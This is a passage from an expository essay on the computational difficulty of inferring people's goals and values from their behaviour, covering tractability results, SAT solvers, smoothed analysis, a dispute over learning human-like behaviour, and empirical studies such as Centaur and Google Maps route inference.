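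### Few goals and few candidates

Real cases may be small in the ways that affect how hard inference is. Cognitive scientists have studied this for goal inference, which is closely related to preference inference but concerns what a person is trying to achieve at the moment. A standard model, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's Bayesian inverse planning, is a network of variables for the person's goals, her actions and the state of her surroundings at each step. Tables give the probability of each action in each state under each combination of goals. The observer sees the states and actions and looks for the most probable goals.

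In 2010, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues showed in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that inferring a person's goals from her actions is easy in the three versions of the problem that Baker and his co-authors had proposed, where she has a single goal, a goal that changes over time, or a series of subgoals that serve one larger goal. But the problem becomes NP-hard if she can pursue any number of goals at once.

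The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula as a person's goals and actions. Each variable becomes a goal she has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action she takes exactly when at least one of the clause's conditions holds. For example, Ana buys a bicycle if she wants exercise, wants to save money or doesn't want a car. She joins a choir if she wants friends, wants to perform or doesn't want exercise. If the observer sees her take every action, the sets of goals that explain her behaviour are exactly the variable assignments that satisfy the formula.

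Restricting some feature of the input can make such a problem easy. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature $k$ if some method solves every instance in at most

$$f(k)\cdot n^{c}$$

steps, where $n$ is the length of the input, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow as fast as it likes. The running time may explode as $k$ grows, but for any fixed $k$ it grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

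Two problems about networks show the difference this makes. The vertex cover problem is to pick $k$ points so that every link has at least one of them at an end. We can solve it by taking any link without a picked point, trying each of its two ends, and repeating. There are at most $2^k$ branches after $k$ picks, so for $k=10$ we examine at most about a thousand, however large the network is. The obvious way to find a clique of $k$ points, all linked to each other, is to try every set of that size, and a network of 1,000 points has about $10^{23}$ sets of ten. Doubling the size of the network multiplies that number by about a thousand.

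Theorists used to cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the reason to think clique has no method like the one for vertex cover. The hypothesis has turned out to be false, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the results that depended on it from a weaker assumption. That assumption directly implies that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable.

Goal inference is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of goals, as long as each goal has only a few candidate values. Blokpoel and colleagues had assumed this limit on values throughout, but the later *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) treated it as a separate restriction. The table gives the results as *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) reports them.

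| What is small | Goal inference |
|---|---|
| Number of goals, candidates per goal | tractable |
| Candidates per goal, improbability of the best explanation | tractable |
| Observed actions, options per action, number of goals | intractable |
| Observed actions, options per action, candidates per goal | intractable |

With three goals and 20 candidates for each, the observer has 8,000 combinations to consider. Five goals with 1,000 candidates each give $10^{15}$ combinations, and fifty goals that are each either present or absent give about as many. A short record of actions doesn't make the inference easier, because a single action can depend on all of a person's goals.

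Inference is tractable when the best explanation, meaning the goals together with the behaviour they produced, was probable before the observer saw anything. Being confident afterwards about what someone wants, as we often are, isn't enough. If the prior probability was at least 1%, for example, the observer can fill in the variables from causes to effects and drop every partial explanation whose probability falls below 1%. The remaining explanations exclude one another, so there are never more than 100 of them.

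This works only if the 1% condition applies to the behaviour as well as the goals. Dora's walk leaves practically no doubt about which drink she wants, yet no efficient observer can name it, because each particular walk was extremely improbable beforehand. A record of 100 choices that could each have gone either way also fails the condition, since its probability is about $10^{-30}$. The restriction therefore covers only people whose behaviour is almost always predictable.

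A more promising restriction concerns how a person's considerations interact. The treewidth of a network is low when its connections are mostly local. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, give a running time proportional to

$$c^{\,w}\cdot n$$

for finding the most probable explanation, where $c$ is the number of values per variable, $w$ the treewidth and $n$ the number of variables. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables, that is 64,000 steps if the treewidth is 6 and about $10^{15}$ if it is 40. Ana's taste in music may have little to do with her views on parking, which keeps the treewidth down. Her budget connects nearly all her choices, but the observer can often handle that by tracking how much money she has left as one more variable.

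Settling for an approximate answer would help an observer with some problems but not others. A fast method can pack a suitcase to within any chosen percentage of the best value, but no similar method exists for finding the largest clique in a graph unless P = NP. Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that approximate Bayesian inference is also NP-hard in general. Sampling possible situations and taking a majority vote can fail when the vote is close. If one explanation wins in 51% of situations and its only rival in 49%, about 23,000 samples make the vote 99% reliable. If the leading explanation's share exceeds half by only one in a billion, the vote needs about $10^{18}$ samples.

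They therefore ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable to define the approximation, name the features assumed to be small in real life, prove that the approximation is tractable when they are small, and give evidence that they are. Research on goal inference has supplied the proofs but little of the evidence. As evidence for low treewidth, Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that computers learn better networks from data when the treewidth is limited, because they are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern, and that human learning probably has a similar limit. This is suggestive, but it concerns people's beliefs about the world more than their desires.

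The evidence for a small number of candidate goals is even weaker. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that most models of goal inference assume a small, fixed set of possible goals, which leaves open how anyone comes up with the right candidates. An experimenter can tell the observer that a person in a maze wants one of three gems, but outside the experiment we have no such list of what a stranger might want from life.

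### A short description may be hard to find

A description of human values also has a limited size. The LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates that a useful description would take between $10^8$ and $10^12$ bytes, which would fit on a USB stick. The low figure is based on the books that a zookeeper or a parent might need, and the high figure on a hundred thick volumes on each of a hundred subjects. The post also estimates that an observer with unlimited computing power would need at most about ten gigabytes of data, mostly human and crop genomes, to simulate people and then study them.

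A bounded description does limit how much data the observer needs. Suppose some $N$-bit description predicts all of a person's choices. By a standard result in learning theory, any $N$-bit description that fits about $0.69\,N/\varepsilon$ random observations will almost certainly be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones. For a description of $10^8$ bytes and an error of 1%, that is about 55 billion observations. Someone who made one choice every second for eighty years would make only 2.5 billion. But the observer can pool observations of many people, since much of the description is the same for everyone.

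None of this makes the description easy to find. Dora's seed is only 100 bits long, yet finding it is infeasible.

The argument from the genome is even less reassuring because, as the post acknowledges, getting from a genome to a person's values takes an enormous simulation. If the genome is the shortest description of human values, those values could be an input on which Antunes and Fortnow's result allows an algorithm to be slow, because they would have a short description but no short one that is quick to unpack.

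The books are better evidence because they already spell out the details. A parenting manual, for example, states in plain language what generations of parents learned by trial and error. A commenter on the post adds that the description becomes much shorter if the observer already has a copy of the internet. That may make many real cases easier, but mainly because people have written down much of the answer, rather than because the answer is short.

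### Simple people can be hard to read

People are also limited planners. Like Beth's five minutes at the switches, this limit is a good answer to hard cases that depend on the person being brilliant.

But behaviour that is easy to produce can be hard to work backwards from, as Dora shows, and a person's procedure can be even simpler than hers. In 2004 Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, there are one-way functions in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. Similarly, a person with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no traits could consult only four of them for each choice. Each choice would be easy to make, but an observer who had recorded about 1,000 of them might be unable to find traits that explain them all.

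Watching such a person for longer helps. Any rule with four yes-or-no inputs can be written as a sum of products of those inputs (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and 1,000 traits have about 40 billion products of up to four. With enough varied choices, the observer could treat each product as a separate unknown and solve linear equations. This method runs in polynomial time, but it needs more choices than anyone makes in a lifetime.

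So limits on people's thinking make their values easier to infer only if the limits are of a helpful kind. For example, if people mostly just add considerations together, each one has a separate, observable effect.

### People who make themselves readable

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike, so that their behaviour is easier to interpret. He calls this mindshaping, building on work by Matteo Mameli, and says it makes coordination "exponentially more tractable". If he is right, real people differ from random instances because a long process of cultural influence has made them easier to interpret.

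Zeppi and Blokpoel tested this idea by matching practices such as rituals and teaching to the restrictions in the model of goal inference. Rituals may reduce how many actions an observer sees, and shared customs may reduce the number of options, but neither makes the problem tractable. Habits and cultural codes could limit how many goals people pursue at once, and teaching and norms could make the link between behaviour and intention less ambiguous. These restrictions are useful, but every known tractable case also requires few candidates per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no practice that ensures this. It doesn't help if everyone has the same goals, because a whole population can share a very long list.

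Some institutions supply a short list of what a person might want. A waiter needs to consider only the dishes on the menu, and a bus driver can assume that a person at the stop wants to get on. These lists work well for the occasions people made them for, but an assistant that had to decide how someone should spend their savings would have no such list.

People can also cooperate with a particular observer. van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) studied how a listener works out what a speaker means, and found that the task is tractable when one interpretation is much more probable than the rest and the speaker has few aims besides communicating. They suggest that such conditions may explain why everyday conversation is so fast. A speaker can often create these conditions on purpose, for example by pointing at the salt and doing nothing else. Dora could do the same by revealing her seed.

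People are probably under more pressure to be readable about some things than about others. Neighbours need to know whether someone will return a borrowed ladder, but they have little reason to care what she would want in a situation that nobody has faced. People also sometimes gain from being hard to read, as in bargaining.

The best evidence that real cases are benign is how quickly people work out what others want. If someone correctly sees within seconds what a friend wants, then some procedure that runs on a brain can solve that case. How often people are right would have to be measured. They also succeed partly because their minds are similar, which gives them a ready-made, though imperfect, model of the other person's planner, whereas a machine would have to get its model from somewhere else.

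### What SAT solvers and neural networks suggest

Some NP-hard problems are often easy in practice. Szeider's *Parameterized Complexity of SAT and Related Problems* reports that SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. A well-known worst-case bound for 3-SAT with just 200 variables is $1.364^{200}$ steps, which would take about twice the age of the universe at one step per nanosecond.

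Better worst-case theory doesn't explain this success. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have some "hidden structure" that solvers exploit. One such structure is a backdoor, a small set of variables that makes the rest easy once their values are fixed. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs to try at most about a million settings of them.

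Preference inference may have backdoors too, and an observer has an advantage over a SAT solver because it can ask questions. If Ana's answers to 20 questions would make the rest of her values easy to work out, the observer doesn't have to try a million combinations of answers. But it has to know which questions to ask, and Ana has to be able to answer them.

In other respects the precedent is weaker. Many industrial formulas describe circuits and programs that engineers built in separate modules so that they could understand them, and nobody designed people that way. The structure also has to suit the method. Szeider (2022) notes that today's solvers are closely linked to a proof system called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that $n+1$ pigeons don't fit into $n$ holes with one pigeon per hole. A child can see why they don't fit,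 but a basic solver struggles with a few dozen pigeons. Anyone can also check a solver's solution by substituting it into the formula, whereas an observer that has inferred the wrong values may never find out.

Neural networks are another precedent. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of only three units can classify a given set of examples correctly. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of connections every day. They can do this partly because they use a network much larger than the smallest one that would fit the examples, which gives the training method many good solutions to find.

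This works well for predicting what Ana will do, but a huge network that fits her behaviour may not separate her values from her planner at all.

### Small random changes

Smoothed analysis is an attempt to explain why methods with terrible worst cases do well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 for the simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs such as the ones in Ng and Russell's method for inferring rewards. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the program's inequalities allow. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs with $n$ unknowns on which it visits all $2^n$ corners.

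Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose the input $x$ and then add a little random noise to every number in it. If $T$ is the running time, $g$ a list of independent random numbers and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, the smoothed running time is

$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,T(x+\sigma g)\,\big].$$

With $\sigma=0$ this is the worst case, and with a very large $\sigma$ it is close to an average over random inputs. They proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the program and in $1/\sigma$. Bad inputs are so isolated that a small random change to one almost always produces an input that isn't bad. Real measurements always contain some error, so a real input is unlikely to be exactly one of the bad ones.

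René Beier and Berthold Vöcking later proved a similar result for the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. If the items' values include a little random variation, finding the best set takes polynomial time on average. This is encouraging for preference inference, because people's values surely vary in small, accidental ways.

But noise in Ana's or Dora's behaviour can't make inference computationally easier. Suppose Dora takes a wrong turn at one fork in a hundred, and some method could identify her drink from these imperfect walks. The observer could then alter one turn in a hundred of a perfect walk at random and apply the method to the result. Her drink would then be easy to infer from perfect walks too, which contradicts the proof that this is hard.

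Adding noise to the values of the suitcase's items changes the problem slightly, so the method solves a neighbouring problem, whose answer is usually nearly as good for the original. Smoothed analysis is therefore most relevant when values are quantities and small errors in them cause little regret. It is less useful when the difficulty lies in a yes-or-no pattern, such as which motive was at work on which occasion.

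### Can a machine learn human-like behaviour?

The closest published dispute is about learning to imitate people, not about inferring their values. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no efficient method can create human-like AI by learning from data. The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

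Ingenia can draw as many pairs of a situation and a human behaviour as she likes from a distribution $D$. She has to find a program $A$ of length at most $K$ that does slightly better than chance at choosing something a person might do. If $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of behaviours that people might show in situation $s$, the condition is

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n),$$

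where $n$ is the length of the description of a situation. For example, if people might do two of eight things in every situation, chance is 25%. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be as small as $1/n$ or any other fixed power of it, so with $n=100$, a score of 26% could be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success is also at least one over some polynomial.

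The theorem, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, states that this task is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides a source of examples, each labelled yes or no, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell which. The proof then shows that a fast learning method for Ingenia would solve this problem too:

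1. Give the examples to the learning method as if they were situations and human behaviours, with $K=k$.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh examples. About 25,000 are enough to tell 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will eventually find one that beats chance; otherwise, no program beats chance. So a fast learning method would give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem.

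Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future can only be a "decoy" that looks human in undemanding tests, and that such systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But exponentially many situations can still be a tiny fraction of the total. There are $2^{100}$ situations of 100 bits, and a system that was wrong in $2^{50}$ of them would be wrong in about one in $10^{15}$.

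Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method examples from an arbitrary source. A method could work on everything people do and still fail on those examples. In the main text, $D$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the appendix the method must succeed on any distribution. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can be valid under the appendix's definition. But then it shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which theorists had known in some form since the 1980s.

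Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with image labels. The proof uses no fact about people, so it would also show that computers can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that they label very well. One could object that ImageNet is a single collection, while intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow. That objection doesn't apply to his other example, telling images of above-average brightness from darker ones. Computers can easily learn to do this for images of any size, but the proof would rule it out too.

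He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula may have only two literals in each clause, in which case a fast algorithm can solve it.

A defender could try to show that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy doubts this defence. People's working memory is small, so they write down their intermediate steps, and learning is easier when the data include those steps. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, learning can become impossible, but only because someone removed the important part. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures, since they may mostly follow ones that somebody has already described, perhaps in the learner's own data.

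The limit on program length is another weakness of the proof, which Guerzhoy doesn't discuss. In the "chance" case, no program of length $k$ works, but a longer one might. So the proof covers only learning methods that must stay within the limit, while engineers usually make their networks larger than necessary. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, but then apply the theorem again with the larger limit. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions close this gap for arbitrary sources, because they defeat every efficient learning method, however long a program it returns.

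Guerzhoy's main objection seems decisive. The theorem about arbitrary sources still holds, but the conclusion about people does not follow from it. Some of the original authors have since repeated that conclusion without answering him. Their standard is also low enough that existing systems appear to meet it in at least one large domain, since a language model continues people's sentences far more plausibly than random words would. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He says the structure of the distribution might make learning easy or hard, and that proving either would require a precise description of it.

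Even a repaired proof wouldn't show that values are hard to infer, because an observer can learn what someone wants without being able to predict everything they do. For example, someone watching Ana pay for lunch by phone can tell that she wants lunch without being able to predict every detail of the payment.

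## How hard real cases have proved, and how to measure it

Psychologists have studied how people work out what others want in small artificial worlds, where the researchers control everything the observer sees.

### Mazes and food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people an animated alien walking through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each of 99 clips stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the wall in the alien's way was solid, people rated A and B about equally likely until the alien had passed it and turned towards one of them. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked around it anyway, people rated B lower early on, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

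In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien had wanted at some earlier point. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models. One model uses only the alien's movement at the point being judged. The others apply Bayes' rule to the whole path and assume that the alien usually takes an efficient route.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal |
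|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Movement at that moment only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These figures measure how closely people's ratings match the models' predictions, not how often people infer the right goal. Baker and colleagues chose a goal before drawing each path but didn't compare people's ratings with it. The crude model fits the ratings almost as well as the best one because a single step is usually enough to identify the goal. The two models' predictions differ mainly when the latest step is ambiguous but the earlier path isn't, and in those clips people used the whole path.

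In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added false beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 such scenes.

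| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

So people come close to ideal Bayesian reasoning when they infer which of a few known goals someone is moving towards in a small space. Many everyday inferences are like this, such as guessing which shop a friend is heading for. They also involve few goals and few candidates for each, and Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inference is tractable under those conditions.

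But with three trucks, a program can check every possibility, so we can learn little from these results about inferring what someone wants from a career or a marriage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which considers every combination of beliefs and desires, could be intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that people may instead guess the student's beliefs first, then infer his desires, then use those desires to correct their guess about his beliefs.

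### Predicting choices

Machines can now predict human choices across a much wider range of tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama, the language model it was built from. Centaur's score is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

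Centaur predicts choices but doesn't recover values, because it returns probabilities rather than a reward function. Many of these experiments also leave little to recover, since the instructions tell participants what to aim for, such as earning points.

Good prediction doesn't even guarantee that a model has captured how people respond to rewards. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one button gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice will predict most rounds correctly, but if it plays the game itself, it never adapts to the swap. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

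Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur on a related game and found that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same game and found that its choices, unlike people's, didn't improve over a long round. Both findings can be true because players can earn similar totals in different ways.

Larger models barely improve prediction on familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models of different sizes on Psych-101. In one family, increasing the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from 0.6 billion to 14 billion improved the score by 0.019, which means the model gave each choice about 2% more probability. Size mattered much more on eighteen experiments from outside the training data. The scores of eight comparable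 models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one.

Oh and Gobet propose using the plateau on familiar tasks to estimate a noise ceiling, the limit that randomness in people's choices sets on prediction accuracy. But models would also plateau if people's behaviour followed a rule that no efficient method can find. All fourteen models would treat a new walk of Dora's as noise. Oh and Gobet warn that Psych-101 may contain structure that this kind of training can't extract. The data also don't track individuals across experiments, so nobody can use them to check whether tastes inferred in one setting hold in another.

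### Estimating what people want

Other systems estimate something like values. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its suggested routes then exactly matched the ones travellers took 16–24% more often.

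This system produces a reward function, but its score again measures how well it predicts trips, and different reward functions can predict the same trips. One cyclist may avoid a road because it is steep and another because it is ugly. If the steep roads in town are also the ugly ones, the two cyclists' trips look the same, but only the first would be willing to take those roads if she got an electric bicycle.

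Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, came closer to recovering individual tastes. They asked 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films, with 20 choices each. The method starts with a language model that lists reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into ten named considerations, such as privacy for dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It then fits a weight $\theta_k$ to each consideration, using the formula

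$$P(\text{chooses } a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k \theta_k u_k}},$$

where $u_k$ is how much more of consideration $k$ option $a$ has than option $b$.

Using the named considerations raised accuracy on choices not used in fitting by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using the same method on ten random combinations of the features that a language model uses to represent the options. Because the considerations have names, their weights also give a readable account of what a person cares about.

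Nobody knows the true weights, so there was no direct way to check the inferred ones. Instead, some participants could approve or remove the method's inferences as they went along. For dilemmas, this raised accuracy by another 4.5 points. For films, accuracy did not change reliably (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the profiles that used their feedback. People's approval of a profile is therefore an unreliable test of whether it is correct.

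Once this method has its ten considerations, computation doesn't limit it, because the fitting problem has a single lowest point that standard algorithms find quickly. The remaining errors must come from having only 20 choices, from inconsistency in people's answers, or from considerations missing from the list. A good list of ten made the problem easy, and the language model could supply one because people have written so much about why they choose things.

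Preferences that fit one kind of choice may also fail to carry over to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this on language models, not people. It asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, including countries and policies. A single ranking per model and domain predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. But, as the paper's title indicates, these preferences failed to work as incentives when the models had something else to do.

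### Why a score doesn't settle the question

Most successes so far come from settings with few options, a known goal or millions of examples. They show that many real cases are easy for current methods, but they don't show how common the hard ones are.

Failures are just as difficult to interpret, because an observer can fail for lack of information, because it has the wrong model of the planner, or for lack of computation. We can separate these causes by comparing three observers. Let $r_{\text{fast}}$ be the average regret of an efficient method that assumes some planner. Let $r_{\text{assumed}}$ be the regret of an observer with unlimited computing power that assumes the same planner, and $r_{\text{best}}$ that of an unlimited observer that knows the true planner and how common each set of values is. Then

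$$r_{\text{fast}} = \underbrace{r_{\text{best}}}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{assumed}}-r_{\text{best}})}_{\text{wrong planner}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{fast}}-r_{\text{assumed}})}_{\text{lack of computation}} .$$

Suppose eight of every ten people in Ana's town prefer the park, but the smell of pastry draws five of those eight to the café. The other two prefer the café and go there. An observer that assumes everyone is rational gets those five wrong. The best possible observer knows about the pastry and guesses "park" for everyone, so it gets only two wrong. If each mistake has a regret of 1, the results compare with Dora's as follows.

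| Case | Missing information | Wrong planner | Lack of computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's town | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dora's walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both observers are wrong half the time, so their scores alone give no hint that only Dora's case is computationally hard.

More data doesn't necessarily remove the error caused by assuming a wrong planner. Kim and colleagues examined two standard methods for learning from several imperfect people. They constructed records that narrow down the possible rewards as closely as one likes, yet both methods still return rewards that are wrong by at least a fixed amount. Their own method, which uses linear constraints, gets the right answer from the same records, so the standard methods didn't fail for lack of information or computing power.

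The last term of the formula can be negative. If an observer assumes the wrong planner, a rough calculation may be closer to the truth than an exact one. A fair test for computational hardness should therefore start with observers that know the true planner.

### Simulated people with known values

The simplest way to get a test subject whose values are known is to simulate one. A researcher picks a reward function, runs a planner on it to produce behaviour, shows that behaviour to the observer, and measures the regret of acting on the reward function the observer infers.

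*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) reports a test of this kind on simulated agents that didn't always act in their own best interests. The method assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect after that action and $\eta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. It inferred the agents' preferences accurately enough to find behaviour that served those preferences better than the agents' own behaviour did.

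This result favours the benign reply, but the assumed planner is much simpler than a person. A more demanding test would use simulated people who form habits, forget things, look only a few steps ahead and switch between motives. If fast methods still came close to the best possible regret for nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that real cases are benign. If fast methods fell far short even when given the planner, while an exhaustive search did not, that would favour the view that the problem is hard on average.

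Such a test is too easy if the simulated people follow the formula that the method assumes. Giving them private lists of considerations that interact as in the parity problem makes it too hard, because real people's considerations rarely interact that way. Fitting the planner to real behaviour doesn't fully solve these problems, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that many combinations of planner and values fit equally well. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several planners that all fit the data. They couldn't use Centaur as it is, because it has no setting for what the simulated person values.

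Language models may appeal as stand-ins for people because they take instructions and behave in more complicated ways than a formula. When *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave such models a set of priorities and inferred their preferences from their choices, the inferred preferences differed from the instructed ones. Estimation error alone doesn't explain the difference, because freely fitted preferences predicted new choices better than the instructed ones did, even when the comparison model could also fit the imperfections in the language models' decisions.

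The paper offers several possible reasons. The agents may have acted on the instructions in an unexpected way, the tasks may have distinguished poorly between priorities, or the assumed model may have fitted badly. Telling an agent what to value therefore doesn't guarantee that we know what it values, so the researcher still has to infer its values.

### Exhaustive search on small cases

A computer can check every possible set of values on a small enough instance. Running an efficient method on the same record with the same assumed planner then measures the last term of the formula directly.

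If a person has one of seven levels of liking for each food truck, three trucks give 343 possible sets of tastes, ten give about 280 million and twenty give about $8\times10^{16}$. The test is therefore practical only up to about ten trucks, or somewhat more if the planner runs very quickly.

A gap that stayed close to zero as the number of trucks rose from three to ten would support the benign reply, while one that widened steadily on most instances would suggest that the problem is hard. But a small gap could be misleading, because the difficulty may appear only at larger sizes, as it does with Dora's seeds and the planted clique. A widening gap could also be misleading, because the researcher may have chosen a poor method. Several quite different methods would have to fail on the same instances before the result was strong evidence that the problem itself is hard.

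The food-truck study contains part of this test. It compares a full model, which evaluates all combinations of beliefs and desires, with a model based on direction of movement, which takes less computation. In a second experiment, people had to infer the positions of three food carts they couldn't see, and the full model evaluated 24 possible arrangements. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements, against 0.61 for the movement model. But Baker and colleagues scored both models by how well they matched people, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy the movement model loses. Nobody seems to have run the full comparison on simulated people with realistic planners.

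### How the cost grows

A researcher can also fix the accuracy, for example at a regret no more than 0.05 above the best possible, and measure how the computation needed to reach that accuracy grows with the length of the environment's short description. Growth as a small power of that length would support the view that real cases are benign, while exponential growth for every known method on typical cases would support the view that the problem is hard on average.

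As with the suitcase, much of the computation may go into planning, because most methods run the planner again for every reward function they try. Rawat and Rust note that one round of the simplest planning method takes about $|A|\,|S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. Suppose a person has five possible actions and her state consists of four quantities, such as money and tiredness, with ten levels each. That gives 10,000 states and about 500 million operations per round. With eight such quantities, a round takes about $5\times10^{16}$ operations.

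Rawat and Rust also cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when planning with continuous quantities. Neural networks may avoid it when similar states have similar values, as they often do in practice. Since real people can't do that much planning either, the test should count how many times the observer has to run the planner, and report separately how much computation each run takes. If the number of runs stays small, inference itself isn't the obstacle.

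Polynomial and exponential growth are easy to confuse over a narrow range of sizes. From 20 to 40 places, $n^3$ and $2^{0.15n}$ both increase eightfold. From 40 to 80 places, $n^3$ increases eightfold again, while $2^{0.15n}$ increases 64-fold. Larger environments can also hide some of the growth by giving the observer more evidence, which makes the target easier to reach.

Existing results cover only parts of this test. The Google Maps system shows that inference can work at a huge scale when the reward is a sum over separate stretches of road. Oh and Gobet measured how large a model must be to match Centaur on familiar tasks, and found sizes from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion, depending on how much of the model they let training adjust. But they varied the size of the model, not of the environment, and measured only prediction.

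### Real records against random ones

Research on SAT solvers offers a way to compare real cases with random ones. Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues run solvers on large collections of formulas and record how long each formula takes. They then train a statistical model to predict the running time from features of the formula, such as the number of clauses per variable and how the variables are connected. Size alone predicts running time poorly, because random formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses can differ enormously in how long they take.

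A similar study of preferences could measure how hard it is to explain a diner's choices with as few rankings as possible. For each real diner, the researcher would create an artificial twin who sees the same menus. If three rankings explain the real diner's choices, the twin would get three random rankings and use one of them, picked at random, for each meal. The researcher would then run the same program on both records to find three rankings that explain each one, and compare how long the two searches take.

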